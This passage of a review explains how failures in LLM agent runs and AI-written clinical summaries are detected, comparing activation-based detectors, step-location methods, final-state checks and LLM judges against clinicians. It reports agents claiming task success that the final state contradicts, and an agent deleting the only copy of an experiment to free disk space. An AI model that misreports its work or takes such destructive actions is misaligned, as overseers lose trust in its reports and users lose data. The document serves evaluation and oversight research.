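Researchers use traces like this to test whether detectors can tell if a run failed (detection) and name the step where it went wrong (location). This run clearly failed, but no single step accounts for all its errors. The agent had no reason to doubt the drug list at step 2, so its mistake with apixaban came at step 5, when it ignored the note it had just read. The creatinine error came at step 3. The missing biopsy doesn't correspond to any step, because the agent never searched for pathology results.

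*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, information that contradicted the error appeared before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A detector therefore often has evidence it can use.

### What AUROC measures

Most detectors give each run a suspicion score. The usual measure of these scores is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose two failed runs score 9 and 4, and three successful runs score 6, 3 and 2. The failed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 against 6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

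A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when failures are rare. One detector that Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* had an AUROC of 0.86. With its alarm set to flag 10% of successful runs, it caught 63% of failed ones. About 98% of its flags were correct, but only because 87% of the runs in the test had failed. If 5% of runs failed, 25% of its flags would be correct, and if 1% failed, 6% would be.

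### Measuring the distance from successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif wanted a detector that a team could set up without first collecting failed runs. Their main test used τ-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state, regardless of what the agent tells the customer. The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now dated model, and it succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs.

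The detector reads the model's activations, which are the numbers inside the model as it computes. Just before each action, it records the 4,096 activations in the model's final layer. It then measures how far they are from their usual values in successful runs:

z = √( (1/d) × Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

Here hᵢ is one activation, μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the steps of successful runs, and d is the number of activations. If every activation is two standard deviations from its mean, z is 2. The run's score is the highest z among its steps, and the alarm threshold is the score that only 10% of successful runs exceed. When Naagarajan and Streif scored a successful run, they left it out of the reference set.

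Naagarajan and Streif call this method label-free because it uses no failed runs, but somebody still has to check that the reference runs succeeded. With τ-bench, the database makes this check automatic, but a hospital would need experts to approve a set of summaries. A few summaries might be enough. In a smaller set of runs, neither cutting the reference set from 21 runs to 5 nor adding failed runs until they made up 30% of it changed AUROC much.

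They compared the activations with several simpler signals:

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated tool calls and text | 0.670 | not given | not given |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| LLM judge (Mistral Small 24B) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

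Counting an agent's steps detects failed runs nearly as well as reading the model's activations, and on the airline tasks the two are almost equal. Failed airline runs tend to be long because the agent keeps trying before it gives up, but failed retail runs are slightly shorter than successful ones. When Naagarajan and Streif controlled for length, the AUROC of the activations fell to 0.679. Their main significance tests compare the activations with transcript length and wording, but not with step count, the strongest of the simple signals.

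Researchers who test a more elaborate detector should therefore report how much it adds to these counts, because an AUROC of 0.75 may come mostly from run length. Length could be especially misleading in a hospital, where the longest runs will probably belong to the patients with the longest records. A detector that relies on length would flag the sickest patients' summaries whether or not they were wrong.

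The failures in this test were also easier to notice than a wrong creatinine value, because in most of them the agent stopped and passed the customer to a human. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures without a tool error, AUROC fell to 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720). Even this group included polite hand-offs, which a doctor would notice. Their test on FinQA is closer to the case of a faulty summary, because the agent answers numerical questions from financial tables and text, and a failure is a confident wrong answer. The activations scored 0.70 to 0.76 across the three models, but transcript length did just as well for one of them.

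The LLM judge labeled 99% of runs as failures, and its underlying probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance. It did badly partly because the transcript often doesn't show whether the task succeeded. A successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The test used one fairly small model with one prompt, so it doesn't show how well LLM judges in general can do.

A hospital that uses a commercial model through its provider's interface usually can't read the model's activations, so it would have to rely on the text. The text signal was fragile. In one comparison, its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when Naagarajan and Streif changed only the model that played the customer.

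### Training a detector on labelled failures

In an earlier paper, *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reported much higher scores for detectors trained on labelled runs. They generated traces from two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, and reduced each trace to 16 features, such as number of steps, time taken and amount of text. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, classified 98% of the stock-market runs and 95% of the research-writing runs correctly. A method trained only on normal runs reached 96% and 90%. More than 60% of the runs were abnormal, so labelling every run abnormal would have been more than 60% accurate.

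These detectors required experts to write down, for each of 637 prompts, the sequence of agents and tools that a correct run should use. A script then labelled a run as abnormal if it left that sequence, used any agent or tool more than once, or logged an error. The most useful features were counts of steps and tool calls. This result is partly circular, because a run that uses a tool twice is abnormal by definition and also has more steps. Many of the failures also weren't silent, because they logged an error. The failures that the detectors missed were mostly short runs that took a wrong path without repeating anything or raising an error.

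Pathak and colleagues list missing details in the final output as a type of silent failure, but they didn't label runs for it. By their rules, a run is normal if the agent calls every expected tool once, even if it then leaves the biopsy out of its summary, but abnormal if the agent sensibly repeats a search after a timeout.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An early mistake matters because later steps build on it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software repair, terminal work and bioinformatics. In software repair, 3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of steps after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5% and 58%. Yet roughly 84% of the failed runs in these two areas ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

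Two human annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to something that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and that led away from any route that could still solve the task. Agreement between the first two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. For at least the bioinformatics runs, the annotators could see suggestions from an LLM judge, which may have raised their agreement.

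Rahman and colleagues then gave 1,423 of the runs to six large models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the best result on each measure. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one score, and its last row follows from the number of faulty runs in each set:

| | Software repair | Terminal work | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps in a faulty run | 28 | 35 | 12 |
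| Named the first mistake exactly | 26.8% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Came within three steps of it | 48.7% | 54.2% | 84.2% |
| F1 for detecting faulty runs | 69.9% | 88.2% | 80.0% |
| F1 from calling every run faulty | 67.5% | 85.7% | 54.3% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a faulty run is much easier than locating the mistake. The last row casts doubt on this for software and terminal work, where the best model barely beats a rule that labels every run faulty. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 in terminal work, but its precision and sensitivity imply that it flagged about half of the 180 correct runs. In software repair, it missed 68% of the faulty runs.

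Location scores need a similar comparison. In three of Naagarajan and Streif's test sets, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and no method they tried did better. The rule does well because when an agent gives up, no single step has ruined the task, so the label by convention marks the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

To find out how often a decisive step exists, researchers replayed each failed run and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. This changed from possible to impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In those failures, a simple position rule did about as well as chance at locating the decisive step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found something similar in coding by restarting agents from different points in 47 failed runs.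 The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through and was never the last step.

Rahman and colleagues argue that guessing the same position every time would not work on their data because first mistakes occur at many different positions, but they don't report a score for this method. About 43% of the failed runs in their study had no single mistake to locate. Other traces contain several mistakes. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports that TRAIL, a public set of recorded runs, has 841 marked errors in 148 traces, an average of about 5.7 per trace. If a summary had three separate faults, a hospital would learn more from a list of suspect steps than from a single answer.

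### Choosing the best of several runs

A small model can learn from human labels to check traces. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. Scout first learned from another model's written explanations of the labels, and was then rewarded for matching the labels on the same runs. For a faulty run, most of the reward came from multiplying the share of correct steps that Scout passed by the share of mistakes that it caught. Scout therefore earned none of this part if it passed every step, even though most steps are correct. Rahman and colleagues say that Scout locates first mistakes better than the large models on 258 held-out runs, but the preprint still has unfilled placeholders, and its text and tables don't give Scout's score.

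They do report what happened when Scout chose between several attempts at the same task:

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal work) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (bioinformatics) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight tasks out of 89. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when it chose from the same attempts. The gain on SWE-bench is less impressive because another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% of the tasks in a single attempt. The BixBench result is encouraging because Scout's training included no bioinformatics.

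None of these gains came from telling an agent about its mistake. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could interrupt a run at the first mistake so that the agent can back out, but they didn't test this. Their data give some reason to doubt that it would help, because agents that noticed a mistake themselves solved the task about as often as those that didn't (76% in both groups in software repair, and 18% versus 16% in terminal work). A specific warning from outside might help more. Choosing between attempts can't help when a tool returns the same wrong value every time.

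### Checking the final state against the agent's report

Another approach is to compare what the agent claims with what it has changed, without examining its steps. If an agent says it has booked a follow-up appointment, a few lines of code can check the booking system. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the final state contradicts. He examined 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by models from eight families. Among the 1,730 failures, 36% were false successes. The share was nearly half for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state. That independent check may explain the difference, although Advani warns that one such domain can't prove it.

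Judging success from the trace was a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tried five LLM judges with several prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. Giving them the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to rate runs with a confident closing message as successful. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs they read would be false alarms. Reviewing the same share of runs using the best judge's ranking would find 13% of the false successes.

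The classifier depends on the vocabulary of the tasks it was trained on. Its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, and recovering most of the loss took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. He also reports an AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone-style apps. Every run in that test had failed, so the classifier only had to separate failures the agent had reported as successes from failures it had admitted, and a monitor could read that directly from the agent's report.

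Final-state checks have blind spots of their own. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, and still passed the final test. Depending on which LLM judge did the audit, between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved contained an irreversible, destructive action. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues which found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that a benchmark had counted as successes. Hospital versions of these failures might look like this:

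| Failure | Check of the trace | Check of the final state |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it booked an appointment but didn't | Can catch it, but LLM judges often don't | Catches it |
| The agent deletes another patient's appointment to make room | Can catch it | Misses it unless the check also looks for unexpected changes |
| The agent infers the right diagnosis from a billing code alone | Can catch it | Misses it |
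| The agent never searches for pathology results and omits the biopsy | Can catch it, because the trace contains no such search | Misses it, because nothing in the record has changed |
| The search tool returns October's creatinine with this week's date | Misses it if the trace has no other value | Catches it only if the check reads the record by another route |

A trace check has to look for harm as well as mistakes. Of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found in their audit, 54% were in steps that human annotators had labeled correct.

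A benchmark's final-state check is stronger than any check available on a hospital ward, because the benchmark's designers define the correct final state in advance. A hospital's code can confirm that an appointment exists, but not that the patient needed it. For an agent that only writes summaries, the equivalent check is comparing the summary with the snapshot. Advani recommends checking the state directly for high-stakes work and would use his classifier only to decide which runs people should read first.

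### No tests yet on clinical traces or in live use

No published study tests any of these detectors on traces from clinical work or on an agent in live use. Naagarajan and Streif used public benchmarks and no real user logs, Pathak and colleagues generated their traces by simulation, and Advani says nobody has tested his approach in production. Rahman and colleagues' bioinformatics runs involved data analysis rather than patient care.

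The closest clinical work, *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), used an automatic classifier to describe how agents fail rather than to raise alarms. The classifier sorted the errors in 12,096 runs by six models working with clinical records. One of its categories is leaving out a required result that the agent had already seen, as happened with the stop note in the invented trace. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* did test judges on clinical traces, but in matched pairs, whereas a detector on a ward has to judge each run on its own.

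A hospital could do the missing test during a shadow run, but experts would have to label each run. A customer-service benchmark labels its runs automatically by comparing databases.

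## Comparisons of automated checkers with clinicians

Nobody has tested a trace detector on an agent in clinical use, but several teams have compared clinicians with automated checkers of finished summaries. In these studies, clinicians and a checker judge the same text, and the researchers measure how often they agree. Some checkers test each claim in the summary against the record, some score the whole summary on a rubric, and others look for particular facts named by a clinician. The agreement rate doesn't show that these kinds of checker miss different faults.

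### Testing each claim against the record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that checks text about a patient against the notes in that patient's record. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into short statements that each make one claim, such as "the patient takes apixaban". Chung and colleagues call these atomic claims.
2. The model splits every note in the record in the same way. The system stores the resulting facts in a searchable database, along with the date and type of each note.
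3. For each claim, the system retrieves up to 50 facts that are close to it in wording or meaning.
4. An LLM judge reads the claim and the retrieved facts and gives a verdict with a reason.

The verdict on each claim is "Supported", "Not Supported" (the facts contradict the claim or back only part of it) or "Not Addressed" (the record doesn't mention it). "Not Supported" corresponds roughly to an inaccuracy and "Not Addressed" to a hallucination.

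In one example, VeriFact found support for 27 of the 30 claims in the summary for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. According to the summary, doctors put him on a ventilator because his septic shock was getting worse, but according to the nursing notes, they did it for a procedure. He did have septic shock, so a reader would have had little reason to question that explanation.

Chung and colleagues tested the system on two accounts of the hospital stay for each of 100 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. A doctor wrote one account, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the other from the notes. The team split both accounts into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 judged each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. The majority verdict became the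 reference, and further physicians decided the 478 statements that the vote did not settle.

| Statements in the LLM-written accounts | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task. Their abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% agreement on sentences with clinicians' 88.5% agreement on atomic claims, which are a different kind of statement. Comparing results for the same kind of statement doesn't settle the question either, because VeriFact was compared with a majority vote, while each clinician was compared with another single clinician. A majority vote contains fewer mistakes than one clinician's verdicts, so any checker will agree with it more often.

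A rough calculation corrects for this. If two clinicians make mistakes independently and agree on 88.5% of claims, each is right about 94% of the time, since 0.94 × 0.94 is about 0.88. By the same reasoning, each is right about 92% of the time on sentences. VeriFact would then be about as good as one clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on atomic claims.

The clinicians agreed much less about errors. Where at least one of them had chosen "Not Supported", agreement was only 31 to 34%. Some of this drop is automatic, because the subset leaves out every statement that all three accepted. But when three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33%, so agreement near that level means they were rarely unanimous in calling a statement unsupported. If two of them accepted a statement and the third objected, the objection counts as a mistake in the reference,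 although the third clinician may be the only one who found the stop order.

VeriFact is probably weak at catching outdated information. It agreed best with the reference when it searched the whole record rather than just the current admission. Adding dates to the retrieved facts didn't help, and Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge was insensitive to the order and timing of events. In the invented case, such a checker could find last October's creatinine of 78 and accept it as this week's. It could also find a dozen old notes that mention apixaban and only one that says the team stopped it. The same Llama 3.1 model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them, so the judge was hardly independent. A newer judge may handle dates better, but a fixed time frame would help with any model.

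Agreement was lower for the doctors' own accounts. Clinicians agreed with each other on 73.3% of the atomic claims and 66.6% of the sentences. VeriFact agreed with the reference on about 79% of these statements when the researchers merged the two negative verdicts, and on fewer when they kept them separate. The doctors had drawn on conversations and notes from other wards that weren't in the database. The same problem can arise when clinicians edit an agent's drafts, because a doctor who adds something the patient has just said will make a correct statement that the checker can't find in the record.

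### What kappa adds to raw agreement

When errors are rare, two raters can agree on almost everything and still disagree about which summaries are faulty. Suppose a clinician and a checker each read 1,000 summaries:

| | Clinician finds a serious error | Clinician finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Checker passes | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

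The checker and the clinician agree on 970 of 1,000 summaries, or 97%, but the checker finds only 5 of the 20 serious errors. A checker that passed every summary without reading it would agree with the clinician on 98%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the checker had picked its 20 summaries at random, both would flag the same summary 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time and both would pass it 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 96.08%, and kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. The checker that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. In their review of 134 studies, Li and colleagues describe a real case in which a judge's raw agreement with experts was 0.80 and its kappa was 0.59.

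A drawback of kappa for safety work is that it treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose two more checkers read the same 1,000 summaries. One finds all 20 serious errors but also flags 60 good summaries, which gives a kappa of 0.38. The other finds only 10 of the errors but raises no false alarms, which gives a kappa of 0.66. A hospital that chose by kappa would install the second checker, which misses half the serious errors.

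Some studies, including the one on VeriFact, report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Kappa can drop sharply when nearly all cases fall into one category, even if the raters rarely disagree, and AC1 was developed to avoid this. For the table above, AC1 is 0.97, almost the same as the raw agreement, although the checker missed three quarters of the serious errors. A high AC1 is therefore not evidence that a checker finds rare errors. To judge that, readers need the four counts in the table, or at least the sensitivity.

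### Scoring the whole summary on a rubric

With a rubric, a rater scores several qualities of a summary instead of judging each statement. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced the PDSQI-9, which adapts the older PDQI-9 questionnaire to summaries written by language models. Experts from two universities, a health system and Epic, which sells health-record software, agreed on its nine items. The rater scores eight of them from 1 to 5: whether the summary is cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised. The ninth is a yes-or-no question about whether the summary contains stigmatising language.

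Each score has a written definition. On the "cited" item, a summary gets 1 if it has no citations or several wrong ones, and 5 if every statement has a correct citation and the most relevant come first. The "accurate" item is meant to reflect hallucinations, and the "thorough" item is meant to reflect omissions.

A physician needs about ten minutes to score one summary of a patient's notes. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Epic, tested whether an LLM judge could do the scoring instead. The judge receives the notes, the summary, the rubric, and the specialty of the doctor who will read the summary. It may also receive a few example summaries that physicians have scored. It returns a score for each rubric item.

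Seven physicians scored 200 summaries of patients' earlier visits to a health system in Wisconsin, though not every physician scored all of them. Language models had written the summaries, each covering three to five visits by one patient. Croxford and colleagues developed the automated judges on 160 of the summaries and tested them on the other 40. The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that newer ones have since replaced. It took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents per evaluation.

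The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures agreement between raters. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. The ICC between o3-mini and the physicians was 0.818 (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854), compared with 0.867 among the physicians themselves. On a second task, listing a patient's active problems from a progress note, o3-mini's ICC was 0.710.

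The study's version of the ICC measures consistency, so it ignores a constant difference between raters. If the judge scored every summary exactly one point higher than the physicians did, the ICC would still be 1. This matters because o3-mini usually gave the same score as the physicians or one point more. Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for such a difference, was 0.677. If a hospital held back every summary that scored below 4 for accuracy, a judge that scored one point too high would release the summaries that physicians would have given a 3.

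The cost of 5 cents per summary is for a single run of the judge, but the ICC measures agreement between the median of seven runs and the median of seven physicians' scores. A hospital with 1,000 summaries a day would pay $50 to run the judge once on each summary and $350 to use the procedure that produced the published agreement.

Croxford and colleagues also had several copies of o3-mini discuss their scores, with one acting as a strict marker and another as a lenient one. The ICC fell to 0.768, although the errors were no longer mostly on the generous side. In one case, the physicians' median score for organisation was 3. A single o3-mini also gave 3, because one event was out of chronological order. In the discussion, both markers praised the chronological order and gave 5, and the model in charge adopted that score, so agreement between copies of the same model did not show that they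 were right.

A rubric score is also hard to act on. The invented discharge summary would probably get high marks for being organised, comprehensible and succinct. The missing biopsy might lower its thoroughness score by a point or two, but a reader couldn't tell from the score that the biopsy was missing. A trivial fault can lower a score by as much. The Mistral judge at Guy's and St Thomas', for example, marked summaries down for not repeating the patient's name.

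### Looking for facts that a clinician has named

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), a senior physician reads a colleague's discharge summary and names three facts that any good summary of the case must include. A language model may suggest facts, which the physician can edit or reject. Ten language models then decide by majority vote whether a new summary includes each fact. They vote separately on whether the summary contradicts it.

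Grolleau and colleagues tested the jury of models on 30 patients who had spent between 2 and 14 days in general medical wards at Stanford, with 90 key facts in total. Two systems summarised each case, and seven physicians judged whether the key facts were present in the 60 summaries. The jury agreed with the physicians' majority verdict with a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.92) for the first system and 0.75 (0.59 to 0.88) for the second. For comparison, each physician agreed with the majority of the other six with an average kappa of 0.67 (0.49 to 0.83) on the first system's summaries.

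The paper concludes that the jury is no worse than a single physician, allowing a margin of 10 points of kappa. The result for the first system supports this. For the second, the jury's advantage was only 2 points, and the 95% interval runs from 11 points worse to 15 points better, so it includes a deficit larger than the margin. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this comparison, but an interval that wide corresponds to roughly 0.03 or 0.04. The jury may well be as good as one physician, but 30 patients are too few to be confident of this.

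A kappa of 0.67 is surprisingly low for physicians who only had to say whether a stated fact appeared in a short text. The wording of the facts may explain part of the disagreement. One item said that the patient went home "with deep vein thrombosis prophylaxis, with anemia at hemoglobin 9g/dL". If a summary mentions the anaemia but not the treatment to prevent clots, one physician may count the item as present and another as absent. A hospital that uses this method should probably put only one fact in each item.

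Measured this way, GPT-4o's summaries contained 48% of the key facts when it was given a single prompt, and 65% when it followed a longer procedure that Grolleau and colleagues also developed. In that procedure, the model adds the progress notes to its draft one by one and then checks the draft. Even the better summaries left out about a third of the facts that physicians considered essential. GPT-4o is old, and current models would probably do better.

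Contradictions were less common, at 10 to 25% across the systems, and some were subtle. One patient had switched from one anticoagulant, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, but the summary said only that the patient had started apixaban. The jury correctly flagged this, because a later doctor would not learn about the earlier drug.

The choice of facts limits what the jury can find. Only 5 of the 90 facts were follow-up actions, the category that includes an unreported biopsy. The physicians also chose the facts from an existing discharge summary, so if its author had forgotten the biopsy, the physicians would probably not have listed it either.

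No such summary exists while the patient is still on the ward. For a planned pilot, Grolleau and colleagues proposed that the treating clinician name a few facts and the jury check the agent's draft against them. This would catch the agent's lapses on those facts, but would miss any fact the clinician forgot to name.

### Which faults each method can find

The differences are easiest to see with the three faults in the invented summary and a fourth, the appointment that nobody had arranged:

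| Fault | Claim checking | Rubric scoring | Key-fact checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban listed as current | Finds it if the search returns the stop order and the judge gives it more weight than older notes | May lower the score for accuracy | Finds it if somebody listed "apixaban stopped" |
| October's creatinine given as current | May accept it, because the value is in the record | May lower the score for accuracy | Finds it if somebody listed this week's value |
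| Biopsy missing | Can't find it | May lower the score for thoroughness | Finds it if somebody listed the biopsy |
| Invented rheumatology appointment | Finds it, because no note mentions one | May lower the score for accuracy | Can't find it, unless it contradicts a listed fact |

Claim checking can't find omissions because it starts from the text of the summary, a limitation that Chung and colleagues acknowledge. The LLM-written accounts in their study had a median of 164 words, compared with 334 in the doctors' accounts. The record supported most of the statements in the LLM-written accounts, but this doesn't show what the model left out.

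To find important omissions, a checker would need to identify which facts in the record matter for this patient. VeriFact already splits the record into facts, so a program could list those missing from the summary, but a good summary leaves out nearly all of them.

Sebastian Fox (2026), in the conference talk *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes*, describes two patients with blood in their urine whose notes both omit a recent holiday. One had been to France, which is irrelevant. The other had been to Lake Malawi, where fresh water can carry the parasite that causes schistosomiasis, so the trip points to the probable diagnosis. A rule to include recent travel would clutter most notes, and a rule to omit holidays would be dangerous for the second patient. Fox trained as a doctor and works for Composo, which builds AI evaluation systems, so he has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary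 checkers fail.

LLM judges do badly at this kind of decision when unaided. Fox, Markham and colleagues found that they were hardly better than guessing at noticing a planted omission. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found something similar with real texts at a German university hospital. They asked six models which of two discharge summaries was more complete. The experts also found this hard to judge, agreeing with each other at an AC1 of 0.51, but the models were clearly worse, with AC1 agreement with the experts ranging from −0.06 to 0.39.

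Another option is to test whether a summary still supports a diagnosis that the full notes support, as *DistillNote* (Oss Boll et al., 2025) proposes. For instance, a team could compare how well a model identifies heart failure from the summary and from the full notes. This needs no rubric or list of key facts, and it measures a consequence of leaving information out. But it covers only the diagnoses that the team decides to test. The invented summary would pass a test for pneumonia even though it omits the biopsy. The comparison also works best as an average over many patients, so it's more suitable for choosing between two versions of an agent than for flagging one bad summary.

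A hospital can combine these methods because they miss different errors. Claim checking would look for unsupported statements, and Stanford uses a similar method to monitor ChatEHR. Fixed rules would catch omitted items that appear in structured lists, such as pending tests and allergies. Checking for key facts would cover whatever the clinician most wants the next doctor to know. All three could still miss an important remark in a free-text note that nobody thought to list, such as the trip to Lake Malawi.

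### How healthcare studies validate their judges

Many studies in healthcare use LLM judges without testing them thoroughly. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies published up to January 2026:

| Feature of the study | Number of studies (of 49) |
|---|---|
| No human validators at all | 13 |
| 1 to 4 human validators | 21 |
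| 5 to 19 human validators | 10 |
| 20 or more human validators | 5 |
| Any test for bias in the judge | 13 |
| Test of whether the judge distinguishes minor from life-threatening errors | 0 |
| Test of whether the judge stays stable over time | 0 |
| Judge in routine use | 1 |

The 36 studies that involved people had a median of three validators, who either wrote or annotated reference answers, scored the same outputs as the judge, or reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards. Li, Akhtar and colleagues regard independent reference answers as the strongest of these methods. A clinician who only reviews a verdict can easily accept a plausible explanation without questioning it.

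In 27 of the 49 studies, all the judges came from OpenAI's GPT family, so they may have overlooked the same things as any GPT models they judged. Comparing a judge with clinicians reveals a shared error only if the clinicians notice it. If the clinicians, the judge and the agent all overlook a biopsy, for example, the study records the judge's verdict as correct.

In the other review, by Li and colleagues, raw agreement between automated judges and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Kappa, reported in 10 studies, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Judges did better on narrow questions with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* fits this pattern, reporting 93.1% agreement with physicians and a kappa of 0.852 for a judge that sorted answers to patients' questions about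 surgery into four categories.

The choice of reference can change these figures a great deal. Li and colleagues mention one judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The first figure greatly overstates the judge's performance, because when experts disagree, almost any verdict will match at least one of theirs.

Disagreement among experts also limits how well any judge can score. In MedHELM, a large set of medical tests for language models, a jury of models agreed with clinicians at an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.47, while the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43. One fair reading is that the jury was as good as a clinician, but it is equally fair to conclude that there was no reliable standard to measure it against.

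In their review, Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework that would require more tests of an automated judge where the risk to patients is higher. One test gives the judge known errors of different severity and checks whether it rates the dangerous ones as worse. Others check whether a verdict changes when the order of the answers or the scoring scale changes. They say the pass marks for these tests are starting points and need calibration on clinical tasks. The framework is sensible, but nobody has shown that judges that pass its tests find more errors on a ward.

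### Finding the serious errors

Few studies report what share of serious errors a checker finds, although hospitals need this figure most. The audit by Pakull and colleagues is an exception. They tested open models that hospitals can run on their own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers. In one task, the models read letters explaining to patients the advice of a tumour board (a group of cancer specialists) and had to flag passages with clinically harmful errors.

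The automated checkers found between 13% and 90% of the errors, and neither medical training nor reasoning guaranteed a higher share. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, found the fewest and a large version of Qwen3 found the most, both with explicit rules in the prompt. A second version of Qwen3, which reasons before it answers, raised fewer false alarms but found only 62% of the errors.

Agreement would have been a poor guide to choosing between the judges. The judge that found 90% of the errors had the lowest AC1, at 0.52, while the median was about 0.84. It presumably flagged many passages that the experts considered harmless. The example of the two imaginary checkers showed the same problem, since the one with the worse kappa found every error.

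Pakull and colleagues also calculated that an LLM judge used in place of the experts would put 57.2% of scores in a different category, pick a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts, and miss 10.2% of the clinical errors. The last figure matches the most sensitive judge's miss rate, so it's probably a best case. They conclude that LLM judges aren't a safe substitute for experts on German clinical texts. The largest model had 235 billion parameters and came out in 2025, and stronger commercial models might do better.

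Results for models released in 2026 are scarce. The review of 134 studies by Li and colleagues includes one in which Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, checked medical concepts. The model's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts but 0.24 on altered ones. The lower figure seems closer to what a hospital would see, because a checker has to recognise when something has changed, but it comes from a single study of a different task.

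Fox's talk describes a test on recent notes but gives few details. His team generated the notes with three commercial "ambient scribes", products that listen to a consultation and write it up. He then built what he considers a strong conventional checker from a leading language model, a detailed rubric, worked examples and some fixed checks. It passed most of the notes, but Fox says one in five of the notes it passed contained a serious error, often an omission.

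The number 847 appears in the title, but Fox doesn't say how many notes the checker passed or who decided which errors were serious. He calls them production notes in the title, but they came from products on the market that his team ran itself. One in five is the share of passed notes that were faulty, not the share of errors that the checker missed. If the checker passed 90 of every 100 notes, 18 of those would be faulty, and at most 10 faulty notes would be among those it flagged. Its sensitivity would then be at most 36% (10 of 28), though this limit depends on the share of notes passed.

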